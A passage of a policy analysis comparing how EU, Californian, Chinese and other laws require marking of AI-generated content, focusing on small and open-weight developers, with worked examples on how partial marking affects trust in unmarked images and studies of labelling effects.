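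Article 50(2) exempts standard editing, changes that do not substantially alter what the user supplied, and systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. Under the European Commission's interpretation, a tool can correct spelling, translate a text, blur faces or colour a black-and-white photograph without marking the result. It must mark a summary, a replaced face, an imitation of a real person's voice, or a photograph whose meaning it has changed by adding a person.

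The Commission relaxes the marking duty in a few more cases on grounds of proportionality. Strictly technical output, such as an engineering design, needs no mark if only a limited group of professionals inside the companies concerned will see it and safeguards keep it there. A video game that generates scenes in real time may be exempt if marking them is not feasible and players know that AI is producing them. Metadata alone may be enough for a car's navigation system if the output cannot leave the car.

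All of these allowances depend on what the system produces and who sees it. A face-swapping tool gets none of them even if it has only 200 users, and a company with a billion users does not have to mark its machine translations.

### Open-source systems and bare models

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, except high-risk systems and those prohibited by Article 5 or covered by Article 50. Images from an open-source generator must therefore be marked, just like those from a closed one.

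According to the European Commission's guidelines, someone who publishes free and open-source software, data or models for others to build into a system has no duties under Article 50, as long as these components do not themselves constitute an AI system "in part or in whole". That phrase is awkward because a model is always part of the system that contains it. But the Commission states elsewhere in the guidelines that Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, and it places other generative models outside the article as well. It only encourages developers of such models to build in marking where this is feasible and proportionate.

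So the exemption that matters for open-weight developers depends on whether they provide a system, and has little to do with openness. A company that publishes only weights has no marking duty, whether its licence is free or restrictive. If it adds a web page where people can type a request and see a picture, it becomes the provider of a system and must mark the pictures, even if the page is free and the code is open.

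The guidelines do not settle the cases in between. Developers often publish weights with a short script that loads them, takes a line of text and saves an image, so anyone with a suitable graphics card can generate pictures with a single command. A regulator could reasonably call that package a system, while the developer could just as reasonably call it a component with a usage example.

When a marking duty doesn't cover weights alone, it falls on whoever turns them into a product. Suppose a three-person company builds a photo app on a model that a much larger company has published. Only the three-person company has the duty. If the model already marks its output, the app maker may rely on those marks but must still show that they meet the legal standard. If the model doesn't, the app maker has to add marks, for example by marking each picture on its own servers before sending it to the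 user.

The developer of an open-source system has to include the marking in the version it releases. The Commission says this responsibility covers the system "as placed on the market" by that provider, which suggests the developer is not responsible for copies that others alter. A company that deletes the marking code and offers the program under its own name becomes a provider itself. Someone who deletes the code to make pictures for private use has no duty under Article 50.

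The Act does not cover a system that researchers, including those at universities, develop and use solely for scientific research. They lose this exclusion if they also offer the system for other purposes.

### What a small provider can plead

The limit of technical feasibility gives small providers little room to avoid marking, because the European Commission considers feasibility an objective matter that does not depend on a provider's resources. A suitable method that is on the market and works with the system's architecture counts as feasible even if the provider has no engineer to install it. No provider has to use a method that is still experimental.

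The Act also explicitly mentions cost. The Commission weighs the cost of a method against how much the marks would help people to recognise AI-generated content. Its examples, including the navigation system and the engineering design, all concern outputs that are unlikely to deceive the public. This approach does not help a start-up with a realistic face generator, because marks on its pictures are as useful to the public as marks on anyone else's. A court could read the Act's reference to cost more generously and take the provider's means into account.

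Size does affect the fines. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized enterprises it is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €10 billion can be fined up to €300 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000. Read literally, the rule sets the maximum at zero for a start-up with no turnover, a category that includes quite a few developers of free software.

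### The code of practice and marks in the weights

Providers can show that they comply with Article 50(2) by signing and following the EU's voluntary code of practice on marking. Its drafters initially wanted open-weight developers to do more than the Act requires. JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reports that the first draft, from December 2025, called for these developers to encode marks in their models' weights during training, so that companies building on the models could comply more easily. The draft also recommended that providers' terms of service prohibit removing watermarks, which is hard to combine with a licence that lets anyone modify the software.

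The second draft, from March 2026, reduced model-level marking to an encouragement and accepted a notice in the documentation for releases under open licences. The final code of 10 June 2026 also leaves model-level marking voluntary. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* explains that the code's requirements apply to systems, while developers of standalone models may sign the code and are encouraged to build in marking.

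A binding rule for weights would have been hard to reconcile with Article 50, which does not cover bare models. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the code adds no obligations to those in the Act and separates the measures needed for legal compliance from voluntary ones.

Small app makers may be worse off under the final code. If marks in the weights proved durable, the model developer's work could have served every app built on the model. Instead, each app maker has to arrange its own marking, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found that this group marked its output least often before the duty began.

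The code offers small firms some help with detection. According to Freshfields, signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors interoperable, so that people do not have to try one provider's detector after another. Signatories may use a standard interface that sends each query to the right detector, or embed a public signpost in the content showing which detector to use. They may also use a shared detector run by a consortium of signatories, which small and medium-sized firms could join instead of building their own. The code also accepts any other solution that works comparably well.

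About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. The code is open to deployers as well as providers, so the total can include organisations that do not provide generators. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* explains that organisations that do not sign have to justify their own methods. The European Commission suggests that they compare these methods with the code measure by measure, and warns that authorities may send them more requests for information. Because compliance takes more than one marking technique, a small developer that does not sign may have to justify a whole combination by itself.

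### California's million-user test

California's legislature passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. The law applied to a "covered provider", meaning a person who produced a generative AI system that had more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users and was publicly accessible in California. It did not require those users to be Californian.

A covered provider had to include a latent disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users the option of a visible label, and provide a free tool for checking whether content came from its system. These duties began on 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's. SB 1000 took effect on 30 September and removed the user threshold, which had applied for less than two months.

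SB 1000 now defines a covered provider as anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California (CalMatters, 2026). It took effect immediately as an urgency measure, so any small developer it newly covered had no time to prepare. The EU, by contrast, gave providers of existing systems four months to prepare.

California still uses a user threshold for platforms that distribute content. From January 2027, large online platforms, defined as those with more than two million unique monthly users in the preceding 12 months, must detect provenance data in the content they distribute and show it to users. A user count works better here because a platform's audience is a fair measure of how many people would see the information.

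### Why California removed the test

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) gives two reasons for the change. The first is to ensure that people who download and modify open-source systems must also include disclosures. The second, from the bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, is that adding provenance data under current standards costs little "relative to costs of model development".

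These reasons apply to different people. A company that has spent $10 million training an image model will hardly notice the cost of adding signed metadata. But someone who modifies a downloaded model has usually spent very little, so marking could easily cost more than development did. The author's argument about cost is therefore much stronger for covering small companies that train their own models than for covering modifiers, the target named in the Senate analysis.

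Almost nobody objected to the bill, which the Senate passed 33 to 1. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded no opposition in June. The Center for AI and Digital Policy welcomed the end of the threshold, and the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy approved of making all creators of generative systems responsible. TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, asked for an exemption for business customers, which the final law does not contain. None of the groups that took a position mainly represents hobbyists or open-source developers, so the lack of opposition is weak evidence that the duty is easy for them to meet.

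California does not seem to have planned an enforcement campaign against the newly covered developers. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reports that the wider definition might lead to more court cases, but that the state's Department of Justice expected no significant costs.

### What made the wider duty lighter

SB 1000 widened the law but also removed some of the work it required. The change that helps small developers most is probably the one to the verification tool. The law requires developers to provide a free tool that accepts uploads and web links and that other software can call directly. A developer may now send users to a third party's tool instead, as long as that tool complies with the law, can read the developer's disclosures and is easy to find in the interface of the developer's system. The last condition depends on the system having an interface, so it is unclear how someone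 who publishes only weights would use this option.

The optional visible label has also been removed. Legislators worried that people could easily fake such labels and confuse viewers. ForensicVB, a company that supported the bill, added that offenders reportedly label real images of child abuse as AI-generated so that investigators will give them less attention.

A provider now has to include the latent disclosure only "to the extent it is technically feasible". SB 942 had applied a similar limit to parts of the duty, including a requirement to convey certain information as far as was "technically feasible and reasonable". SB 1000 extended the feasibility limit to the whole disclosure and dropped the word "reasonable". This change helps developers whose technology cannot carry a mark. Developers that could add a mark but find it too expensive may be worse off, because they might have used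 the word "reasonable" to argue about cost.

Several smaller changes also reduce the burden. Cropping, resizing, colour changes and other minor modifications no longer count as altering content. Providers that license their systems have lighter duties towards licensees and do not have to monitor them. Systems designed mainly as assistive technology, such as synthetic voices for people who cannot speak, are exempt until 2029.

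Other parts of the law became stricter. SB 942 had exempted services that provide only their own films, television, streaming or "interactive experiences", but SB 1000 keeps this exemption only for video games. The latent disclosure must still be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent feasible. It must also give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation, a unique identifier and whether the system created or altered the content. A hobbyist who publishes a model under a pseudonym might object to being named in every picture that strangers make with it. In the EU, a mark only has to identify the content as artificial.

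California's penalty is $5,000 per violation for developers of any size, and each day counts as a separate violation. For a start-up with a turnover of €2 million, about two weeks of violations would match the maximum EU fine of €60,000. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion would owe about $1.8 million for a full year of violations, or 0.02% of its revenue. California's penalty therefore deters small developers far more than large ones, and the EU's fines do the opposite.

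### Whether the laws cover a file of weights

California's law does not separate models from systems as clearly as the EU's does. It defines a generative AI system as an artificial intelligence that can generate synthetic content, which could describe a model by itself. It also defines a hosting platform as a website that offers a generative AI system's source code or model weights for download. This implies that someone who publishes weights has produced such a system. On that reading, a developer who releases only model weights is a covered provider in California, though not in the EU, and would have to add marks as far as the technology allows.

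California's definition, unlike the EU's, does not require commercial activity, so someone who uploads an image generator for fun seems to have the full duty there. The law does not cover people who modify a model and keep it to themselves, because their systems are not publicly accessible.

It is less certain whether the law covers LoRA files, the most common kind of modification. A LoRA file works only in combination with a base model, so its maker could argue that it is not a generative system. But the legislature wanted to include people who modify open systems, and a court might decide that the maker has "produced" the combination. The table applies both laws to five typical cases.

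| Case | EU | California, August–September 2026 | California now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid face-swapping app with 20,000 users, built on an open-weight model | Must mark | No duty | Must mark |
| Free open-source image program that a company offers for download | Must mark | Duty only above a million users, whom nobody can count reliably | Must mark |
| Company that publishes only the weights of an image model | No duty, but encouragement to mark | Same difficulty in counting users | Probably must mark where feasible |
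| Hobbyist who uploads a LoRA file that imitates a real person | No duty | Almost certainly no duty | Unclear |
| Small chatbot that writes only text | Must mark | No duty | No duty |

EU law clearly covers more than California's when a model generates text. California requires latent disclosures only in images, video and audio, so most developers of open-weight language models have nothing to mark under its law.

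### Labelling laws in Asia and Washington State

China has required labels on AI-generated content since 1 September 2025, also without a size threshold. Its *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* apply to companies that provide online services. These companies must put an implicit label in the metadata of each file they generate, identifying the content as synthetic and naming the provider. Content that might mislead the public also needs a label that people can see or hear. A provider may omit this second label if a user asks, but it must make the user responsible for labelling and keep a record for at least six months.

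The measures do not exempt open-source services. They regulate services, though, so a developer that only publishes weights and offers no service to the public in China is probably outside them, much as in the EU.

The biggest difference between the Chinese and EU rules is that China requires platforms to help identify AI-generated content, while the EU only encourages them to. Platforms in China must check uploaded files for implicit labels and tell viewers what they find. If a file has no label but the platform detects other signs of AI generation, it must warn viewers that the content may be synthetic. This covers some pictures that people make with open-weight models on their own computers, without a service provider, though the warning is only as accurate as the platform's detector.

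South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires businesses that offer generative AI to label its output, with no size threshold. Fines can reach 30 million won, roughly $20,000, but the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year. India's rules for online intermediaries, amended in February 2026, require services that let people create synthetic audio or images to label that content and, where technically feasible, embed lasting metadata. The largest social media platforms must also ask users to declare such content. Washington State passed a law in 2026 that follows the original version of California's law, including the threshold of one million monthly users that California has since dropped.

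### The three main regimes side by side

| | EU, Article 50(2) | California, SB 942 as amended by SB 1000 | China, labelling measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Providers of generative AI systems | Anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state | Companies that provide online services |
| Size test | None | None since 30 September 2026; previously more than one million monthly users | None |
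| Open-source systems | Same duty as closed systems | Same duty as closed systems | Same duty if offered as a service |
| Bare weights | No duty; voluntary marking encouraged | Probably covered, as far as marking is feasible | Probably no duty |
| Content | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video and audio | Images, video, audio, text and virtual scenes |
| Visible label | Separate duty of deployers, for deepfakes and some texts | Not required | Required where content might mislead the public |
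| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher; for small and medium-sized firms, whichever is lower | $5,000 for each day of violation, whatever the provider's size | Set by other Chinese laws |

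## Arguments for and against marking duties for small and open models

People who want marking duties to cover everyone argue that marks are useful only if most synthetic content carries them, and that much of the harmful content comes from small developers or open models. They add that marking is cheap, and that people who want to deceive others would switch to any tools the law exempted. Opponents reply that determined abusers will remove the marks, and that the overheads are a heavier burden for a volunteer than for a firm. They also argue that the fear of penalties may stop people from publishing models, and that marking some fakes makes the unmarked ones more believable.

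Several of these views came up in the debate on California's SB 1000. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED) wanted provenance data on all AI-generated content, while TechNet worried mainly about liability. No group spoke mainly for hobbyists, so the volunteers' case against the duty went largely unargued.

### What a missing mark tells the viewer

Suppose that 30% of the images on a social network are synthetic and that only synthetic images carry marks. Of every 1,000 images, 300 are synthetic and 700 are not. If 60% of the synthetic images carry a mark that the network can read, the other 120 look the same to its software as the 700 real ones. An unmarked image is therefore one of 820, and the chance that it is synthetic is 120 in 820, or 15%. In general, if s is the share of images that are synthetic and r is the share of synthetic images with a readable mark:

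P(synthetic | unmarked) = s(1 − r) / [s(1 − r) + (1 − s)]

| Synthetic images with a readable mark | Unmarked images per 1,000 | Synthetic images among them | Chance that an unmarked image is synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| 10% | 970 | 270 | 28% |
| 60% | 820 | 120 | 15% |
| 90% | 730 | 30 | 4% |

A missing mark is a fairly good reason to think that an ordinary picture is real if 90% of AI-generated pictures are marked, but it is almost no evidence if only 10% are.

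The harm from an exemption depends on what share of synthetic images the exempt tools make. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of all images are synthetic, that large providers make 80% of those, and that 95% of theirs carry readable marks. If nobody else marks anything, 76% of synthetic images are marked, and an unmarked image has a 9% chance of being synthetic. Extending the duty to small providers, and getting readable marks on half of their images, lowers that chance to 6%. If small tools instead make half of all synthetic images and are exempt, the chance is 18%. The case for extending the duty therefore gets stronger as image generation moves to small apps and home computers.

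The average also combines ordinary and malicious images, which carry marks at different rates. Suppose that 10 of the 300 synthetic images are malicious and that their makers avoid or remove the mark on nine of them, while 95% of the other 290 keep theirs. About 724 images are then unmarked, and only 3% of those are synthetic. But 1.2% of the unmarked images are malicious, compared with 1% if nobody marked anything, because marking removes most of the harmless synthetic images from the unmarked pool but only one of the ten malicious ones.

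A missing mark makes an image less likely to be malicious only if malicious images carry marks more often than images overall, including real photographs. In this example, more than about 28% of malicious images would have to carry marks. Wide coverage can therefore help people distinguish ordinary illustrations from ordinary photographs without giving them any reason to trust a picture made to fool them. A mark is still useful at any level of coverage, because a marked image is almost certainly synthetic unless someone has forged the mark.

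### What small and open generators contribute

Before the EU duty began, companies running their own models usually marked their images, according to the survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues. But the survey found marks in only 6 of the 15 systems that used another company's model through an API, 2 of the 10 on Hugging Face, and 3 of the 15 that offered a model under their own brand without naming its developer. Some of these systems marked only some of their images.

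Overall, 38% of the generators marked their images, but the share of synthetic images with marks was probably higher because popular generators make more images. However, 12 of the 19 systems with marks used metadata, which many websites strip, so fewer marks would have been readable when a viewer saw the image. If 38% of synthetic images had carried readable marks, an unmarked image in the example above would have had a 21% chance of being synthetic.

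Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large companies mark their output partly out of self-interest. Many of them run social networks or search engines that they don't want filled with synthetic images, and training on AI-generated content can make a model worse. A five-person app company has neither concern, and its customers may prefer images with no sign of AI. Small firms therefore have little reason to mark their output voluntarily, which is a good argument for a legal duty.

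The best evidence that open models contribute to harm comes from Hawkins and colleagues. They collected every model variant on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity", which uploaders use for real people, and then checked 15,349 variants of two open model families by hand, on Civitai and Hugging Face. Deepfake models of identifiable people made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the variants of Flux, a newer family from Black Forest Labs. By December 2024, they made up 44% of new Flux LoRA files on Civitai. Not all the targets were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

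Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they measured the supply of tools and not the number of fakes. They also did not count fakes from closed generators, though they note that output filters often make closed models harder to misuse in this way. The study leaves little doubt that open models are a major source of fake images of real people, but it does not show what share of all such images come from open models.

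Small commercial operators matter too. "Nudification" websites, for example, turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that people visited these sites more than 200 million times in the first half of 2024, and it blames open-source models for making the technology cheap and accessible. The sites run on servers, so their operators could mark every picture if they chose to obey the law.

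However, marks do relatively little against this kind of harm, because a fake nude humiliates its subject even if everyone knows it is fake. A mark might still help a platform find and remove copies, or help a victim prove that the picture is not real. Marks should help more against fraud and political deception, where the harm depends on people believing the fake, but the evidence that small or open tools are responsible for those harms is much weaker. For example, the committee's accounts of the Hong Kong video-call fraud and the fake Slovak election recording do not identify the generators used.

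### What marking costs

Senator Becker argued that marking is cheap compared with developing a model. The California Senate's privacy committee printed his argument without a figure, and the Assembly committee's later analysis did not include one either. Without a published estimate, it helps to consider each part of marking separately.

Adding a watermark to an image costs very little, and adding metadata is even simpler. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use a free, open-source library that adds and detects watermarks.

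Signing the metadata is harder for open software because a signature depends on a secret key. A company that generates pictures on its own servers can keep the key there, but a program that runs on the user's computer would have to include it, and anyone who extracted the key could sign whatever they liked. The developer can leave out the signature, ask every user to obtain a key, or have the program send each picture to a server for signing. The last option costs money and gives up the privacy that leads many people to use a local model. A closed provider of the same size does not face this choice, so the burden comes from openness as well as from a lack of money.

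Most of the remaining work takes about the same time whatever the developer's size. The developer has to provide a way to check marks, keep it working and document what it does. If this took a hypothetical 80 hours in the first year, it would use about 0.5% of a ten-person firm's working time, but nearly a third of the time of a volunteer who gives the project five hours a week.

Shared tools can reduce the fixed costs considerably. California lets developers send users to another party's checking tool, and the EU's code of practice allows firms to share one. At a press conference in August 2026, CITED's David Evan Harris predicted that the rules would help new technology companies that provide verification tools, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026). A speaker from one such company, Encypher, also supported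 the law. If these companies let small developers use their tools for free, the volunteer's 80 hours could shrink to a few. If they charge, the developer must pay, because California law requires the tool to be free to the public.

Marking is probably a light burden for a small company with a server, as Becker says, but less clearly so for a volunteer whose program runs on other people's computers. For someone who makes a LoRA file in 15 minutes, almost any paperwork would take longer than the training. The file also cannot add metadata or a watermark to a finished picture by itself, because other software generates the picture.

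### Whether misuse would move to exempt tools

Becker cited this concern when Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, asked him to exempt synthetic voices that people use in place of speech. According to the Assembly committee, he feared that an outright exemption would let bad actors avoid disclosure. As a compromise, he proposed in June 2026 that the mark state that the tool was designed as assistive technology. The final law went further and exempted such tools until 2029.

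People do seem to value tools that don't mark their output. In a survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues, five of the nine generators that put visible labels on pictures let users remove them, sometimes by paying for a subscription. Rijsbosch and colleagues also warn that visible labels could drive users to providers that ignore the law. But both points concern labels that spoil a picture. Ordinary customers have little reason to change apps over a watermark they cannot see.

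Some abusers have already moved to small or open models for reasons other than marking. The main closed generators are likely to refuse requests for sexual images of a real person, so a marking exemption would hardly change which tool people choose for making them. The exemption would matter more to people whose requests look innocent. When a few generators refused to draw Donald Trump in a McDonald's, Rijsbosch and colleagues asked for a photograph of floods in Maastricht instead. Someone planning a fake charity appeal might want such a picture, and a mark could be the only obstacle.

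If the duty were extended, someone looking for an unmarked generator could still find one, since some tools will not comply. Only 3 of the 40 providers that Rijsbosch and colleagues found through web searches and Apple's app store were based in the EU. But that person would have to search for a tool that breaks the law, which the app stores might eventually remove, instead of picking any small app. This would deter casual deceivers more than professional ones. The argument is plausible, but neither Becker nor Rijsbosch and colleagues measured how many people would switch.

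### Whether the duty burdens only honest users

Hawkins and colleagues favour watermarks but concede that people who run a model locally may be able to remove them. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, add that people who spread misinformation might evade a labelling system because unlabelled posts would seem more credible. If only abusers evade the system, everyone else still has to mark their content, and the public gains little protection.

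This objection is convincing for skilled and determined abusers, but many abusers are neither. A schoolboy who uploads a classmate's photograph to a website gets whatever file the website gives him, and he may not know that it contains a mark. Whether the file is marked then depends on whether the website's operator left marking switched on.

The survey suggests that some operators leave the watermark on, perhaps without noticing. Rijsbosch and colleagues found the open-source library's watermark in the output of six systems whose providers did not mention it anywhere, but not in many other systems that used models from the same two companies. An app maker can lose the mark without intending harm, just by replacing the part of the software that adds it.

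Marks on images from honest users can also help moderators find malicious ones. In the example with ten malicious images, those ten make up about 3% of all synthetic images but 38% of the unmarked ones. A moderator who can recognise synthetic images another way, such as with software that looks for traces of the generation process, could concentrate on those without marks. This works only if the other method is reliable, and such software often performs poorly on images from models it was not trained to detect.

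However, marking burdens honest users beyond the work of compliance. Disability Rights California pointed out that people with conditions such as motor neurone disease use synthetic voices to say their own words. A mark would label those words as AI-generated and could reveal the speaker's disability.

Honest publishers can also lose readers' trust. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI-generated image. Among readers who thought the picture was AI-generated, demand for the outlet's newsletter was about 10 percentage points lower, and so was its perceived quality, even when the photograph was real. Labelling the AI image reduced this effect slightly. A small news site that openly uses an AI illustration may therefore do better than one whose readers suspect AI use, but worse than one whose readers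 never think of AI.

### Liability and the decision to publish

TechNet told the Assembly committee that companies could become liable for content that their customers' users made without the companies' knowledge or control. It also complained that the bill left model developers to police the firms that build on their models. The final law partly addresses the second complaint by not requiring developers to monitor the firms they license to, but it does not address the first.

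A volunteer's main risk comes from failing to mark at all. Under California's law, a developer whose program breaches the duty for 30 days could owe $150,000, whether that developer is a company or a student. The Senate's privacy committee notes that the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can all sue, so a volunteer cannot rely on one office deciding not to. The duty applies only as far as marking is technically feasible, but proving in court that it was not feasible would take a volunteer a good deal of time and money.

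The easiest way for a maintainer to avoid the penalty is to take the program offline. People would still have the copies they had already downloaded, but those copies would no longer receive updates, including any that added marks. If enough maintainers did this, the duty could reduce marking among the tools it was meant to cover. It is unknown how many would, because California's wider duty is only about two months old and developers rarely announce a decision not to publish.

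Europe's rules create a different incentive. The marking duty does not cover bare weights, so a developer worried about it can keep publishing weights and leave out the interface, where marking would have been easiest to include. Other people would then write their own interfaces, with or without marks. The rule could therefore discourage open developers from shipping marking software, since they have fewer obligations if they provide less.

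### Whether marking some fakes makes others more believable

Becker himself made a version of this argument when he objected to the visible labels in California's original law, partly because they imply that unlabelled content is authentic. The remaining marks are invisible to viewers, but from January 2027 large platforms in California must show users the provenance data they detect, so the experiments on visible labels will then be relevant to hidden marks too.

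In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that warning labels modestly reduced belief in the claims in AI-generated images, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. How labeling affects belief in posts without labels is harder to determine.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each, six with real photographs and six with images made or altered with AI. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images carried a label, "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants judged whether the events in the pictures had really happened. Labels reduced the perceived authenticity of AI images by about 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing labels also raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by roughly 0.05 standard deviations.

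A larger study, the preprint *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, supports the same conclusion. In two experiments with 11,044 people in total, labelling only some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels also made people less willing to believe or share posts that made true claims but used AI images.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 1,354 people in the EU and the United States 24 posts that paired true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image was labelled and 82.1% of the time when it was not. But people who saw labels were worse at rejecting false claims with human-made images, and they doubted more of the true claims with AI images. Labels slightly reduced participants' overall ability to tell true claims from false ones,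 from 0.47 to 0.41 on a scale where zero means guessing. Participants seem to have taken an "AI-generated" label as a sign that the claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) provides contrary evidence from text. One group saw labels on only half of the AI-written headlines, and the study found no significant effect on the unlabelled ones. Altay and Gilardi had not planned this test in advance, and their sample of 1,976 Americans might have been too small to detect an effect as slight as the German one. Headlines may also differ from pictures, which people are more used to treating as proof.

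The increase in trust is sometimes justified. In the experiment by Adena and colleagues, many people believed that even the real news photograph was synthetic. If labels make such readers a little more willing to accept genuine photographs, they correct an error. Where coverage is high, a viewer who trusts unmarked images more is right about most of them, but the extra trust does harm when an unmarked image is fake.

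A rough calculation from the German figures shows when this harm would outweigh the benefit. The calculation assumes that the boost of 0.05 applies to every unlabelled fake, however many others have labels. Labelling half of the fakes changes average belief in fakes by 0.5 × (−0.27) + 0.5 × 0.05, a fall of 0.11 standard deviations. The two effects cancel out when about one fake in six has a label, so even fairly patchy labelling reduces belief across all synthetic images. But if only one in ten malicious fakes has a label, average belief in them rises by about 0.02 standard deviations, a tiny increase that rests on one experiment's estimate.

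Requiring large providers to mark their images can lead viewers to trust unmarked images more. As long as that requirement exists, this side effect is a reason to extend it to small developers, because exempting them would leave more unmarked fakes in circulation. It would count against extension only if viewers' trust in unmarked images grew faster than the number of unmarked fakes fell, which could happen if the public came to believe that the law covered everything. A regulator can reduce this risk by having platforms say "no provenance information found" without suggesting that the image is real.

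Even complete coverage would not solve the problem that Höltervennhoff and colleagues found with human-made pictures. An old photograph with a false caption is not AI-generated, so no marking duty would apply to it. Altay and Gilardi suggest a more direct remedy, labelling false content as false. In their experiment, this lowered ratings by 9.3 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for an AI label. But someone has to check each claim first, which is much slower than reading a mark.

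### Scaling the duty to size

Legislators could require every developer to mark its output but scale the rest of the duty by size, which would be a compromise between a full duty and an exemption. Only larger developers would have to run their own checking tools, keep detailed documentation or face the highest penalties. The mark itself would stay universal because adding it costs little per picture, whereas the overheads burden a small team. Both jurisdictions already lighten the duty in part, through shared checking tools and, in the EU, lower maximum fines. California could go further by tying its penalty of $5,000 a day to the developer's means.

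Scaling the marking duty itself to a developer's size would be a mistake, because the people who make the most harmful tools can be tiny by every financial measure. The deepfake variants that Hawkins and colleagues found on Civitai earned their makers only about $1,500 in tips altogether. Just 2,804 accounts uploaded them, and one account uploaded 975. Any threshold based on revenue or staff would put all these uploaders in the lowest tier.

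### Marking by default in shared software

Another option is to put the duty on the few developers whose models others build on. Almost all the outside models that app makers in the survey named came from Stability AI, Black Forest Labs or a few other developers. Rijsbosch and colleagues argue that marks would be more robust if these developers built them in, and that a regulator could supervise a handful of developers more easily than thousands of apps. App makers who wanted unmarked output would then have to remove the marks rather than just not add them.

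The benefit of marking images by default depends on how many people leave the setting on. In the earlier example, where small tools make half of all synthetic images, 18% of unmarked images are synthetic if those tools are exempt. If a default leaves readable marks on 80% of the small tools' images, that figure falls to 5%. If it leaves them on only 20%, the share of surveyed Hugging Face systems that had marks, the figure falls only to 15%. A software default also spares people who make LoRA files most of the burden, because the program that runs the file adds the mark.

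Rijsbosch and colleagues propose two ways to impose such a duty under the AI Act. The European Commission could designate the most advanced image models as posing systemic risk, which would oblige their developers to reduce that risk. This would stretch a category meant for the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission could instead treat a company that offers a ready-to-use API as the provider of a system. That would help with the many apps that rent access to a model, but not with downloaded weights, which need no API.

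A legislature could instead write a narrow rule requiring the maintainers of widely used image-generation software to ship it with marking switched on. The rule should probably let users switch marking off for lawful purposes, because a ban on changing the program would conflict with free-software licences and be hard to enforce on home computers. Since some maintainers are volunteers, the rule would need to come with free marking tools and modest penalties. It would not stop skilled abusers, but more ordinary content would be marked, with little burden on most developers.

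### Limiting the duty to realistic media

An early draft of SB 1000 would have exempted only those video games that were "incapable of producing highly realistic videos or images" that people could confuse with reality. Becker dropped this wording after negotiations with the industry and the Assembly committee. The idea is sensible because a cartoon of a talking cat deceives almost nobody, and a general exemption for tools that cannot produce realistic output would spare many small art tools.

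Deciding which pictures are realistic is difficult. If the duty applied picture by picture, a developer would need software to sort them, which could cost more than marking them all. Existing practice suggests this too, since Rijsbosch and colleagues found that every generator with visible labels put them on all its pictures, not just deepfakes. They think restricting labels to deepfakes would be especially hard for small firms.

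A test of what the whole system can do, like the one in the draft, avoids the sorting. It works well for a closed app that draws only cartoons, but badly for an open model, because a user can fine-tune a cartoon generator to make photorealistic images without the original developer knowing. A law could make whoever publishes the realistic version responsible for marking, though that person may be another hobbyist.

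### Exempting research

Researchers have good reasons to generate unmarked images. For example, a detector trained only on marked AI images might learn to find the mark instead of the signs of AI generation. Exempting experiments that stay inside a laboratory also barely affects coverage, since they add almost nothing to what the public sees.

A research exemption is risky if it depends on who made the model. A university can publish a research model that app makers and hobbyists then use for other purposes. The EU's exclusion for systems used solely in research avoids part of this problem, but not when researchers publish only the model's weights. A better rule would exempt generation for research, whoever does it, and apply the ordinary marking duty to any generator offered to the public.

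## Whether a mark can survive in released weights

A marking duty would be much easier to apply to open-weight models if the mark were part of the weights. Anyone who ran the downloaded file would then produce marked content without installing or switching on anything. Researchers have built such marks, mostly for text. They work well in the released model, but many weaken when people adapt it.

### Marks that sit outside the weights

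Weights only turn a request into raw output, such as pixel values or scores for the next word. Other software saves a picture as a file, writes the metadata and, if the developer wants a watermark, slightly changes the finished pixels. Customers cannot skip these steps when the model runs on a company's servers, but someone who runs the weights at home can choose software that leaves out the metadata and watermark. They can also avoid watermarks planted in an image's starting noise, because the software generates that noise.

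Text watermarks usually depend on surrounding software too. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and a program then draws one token at random, favouring those with high scores. Most text watermarks alter this draw. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who have the weights control the draw and can use the ordinary version instead. An open model's watermark therefore has to be in the weights, so that the ordinary draw produces marked text.

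### Counting favoured words

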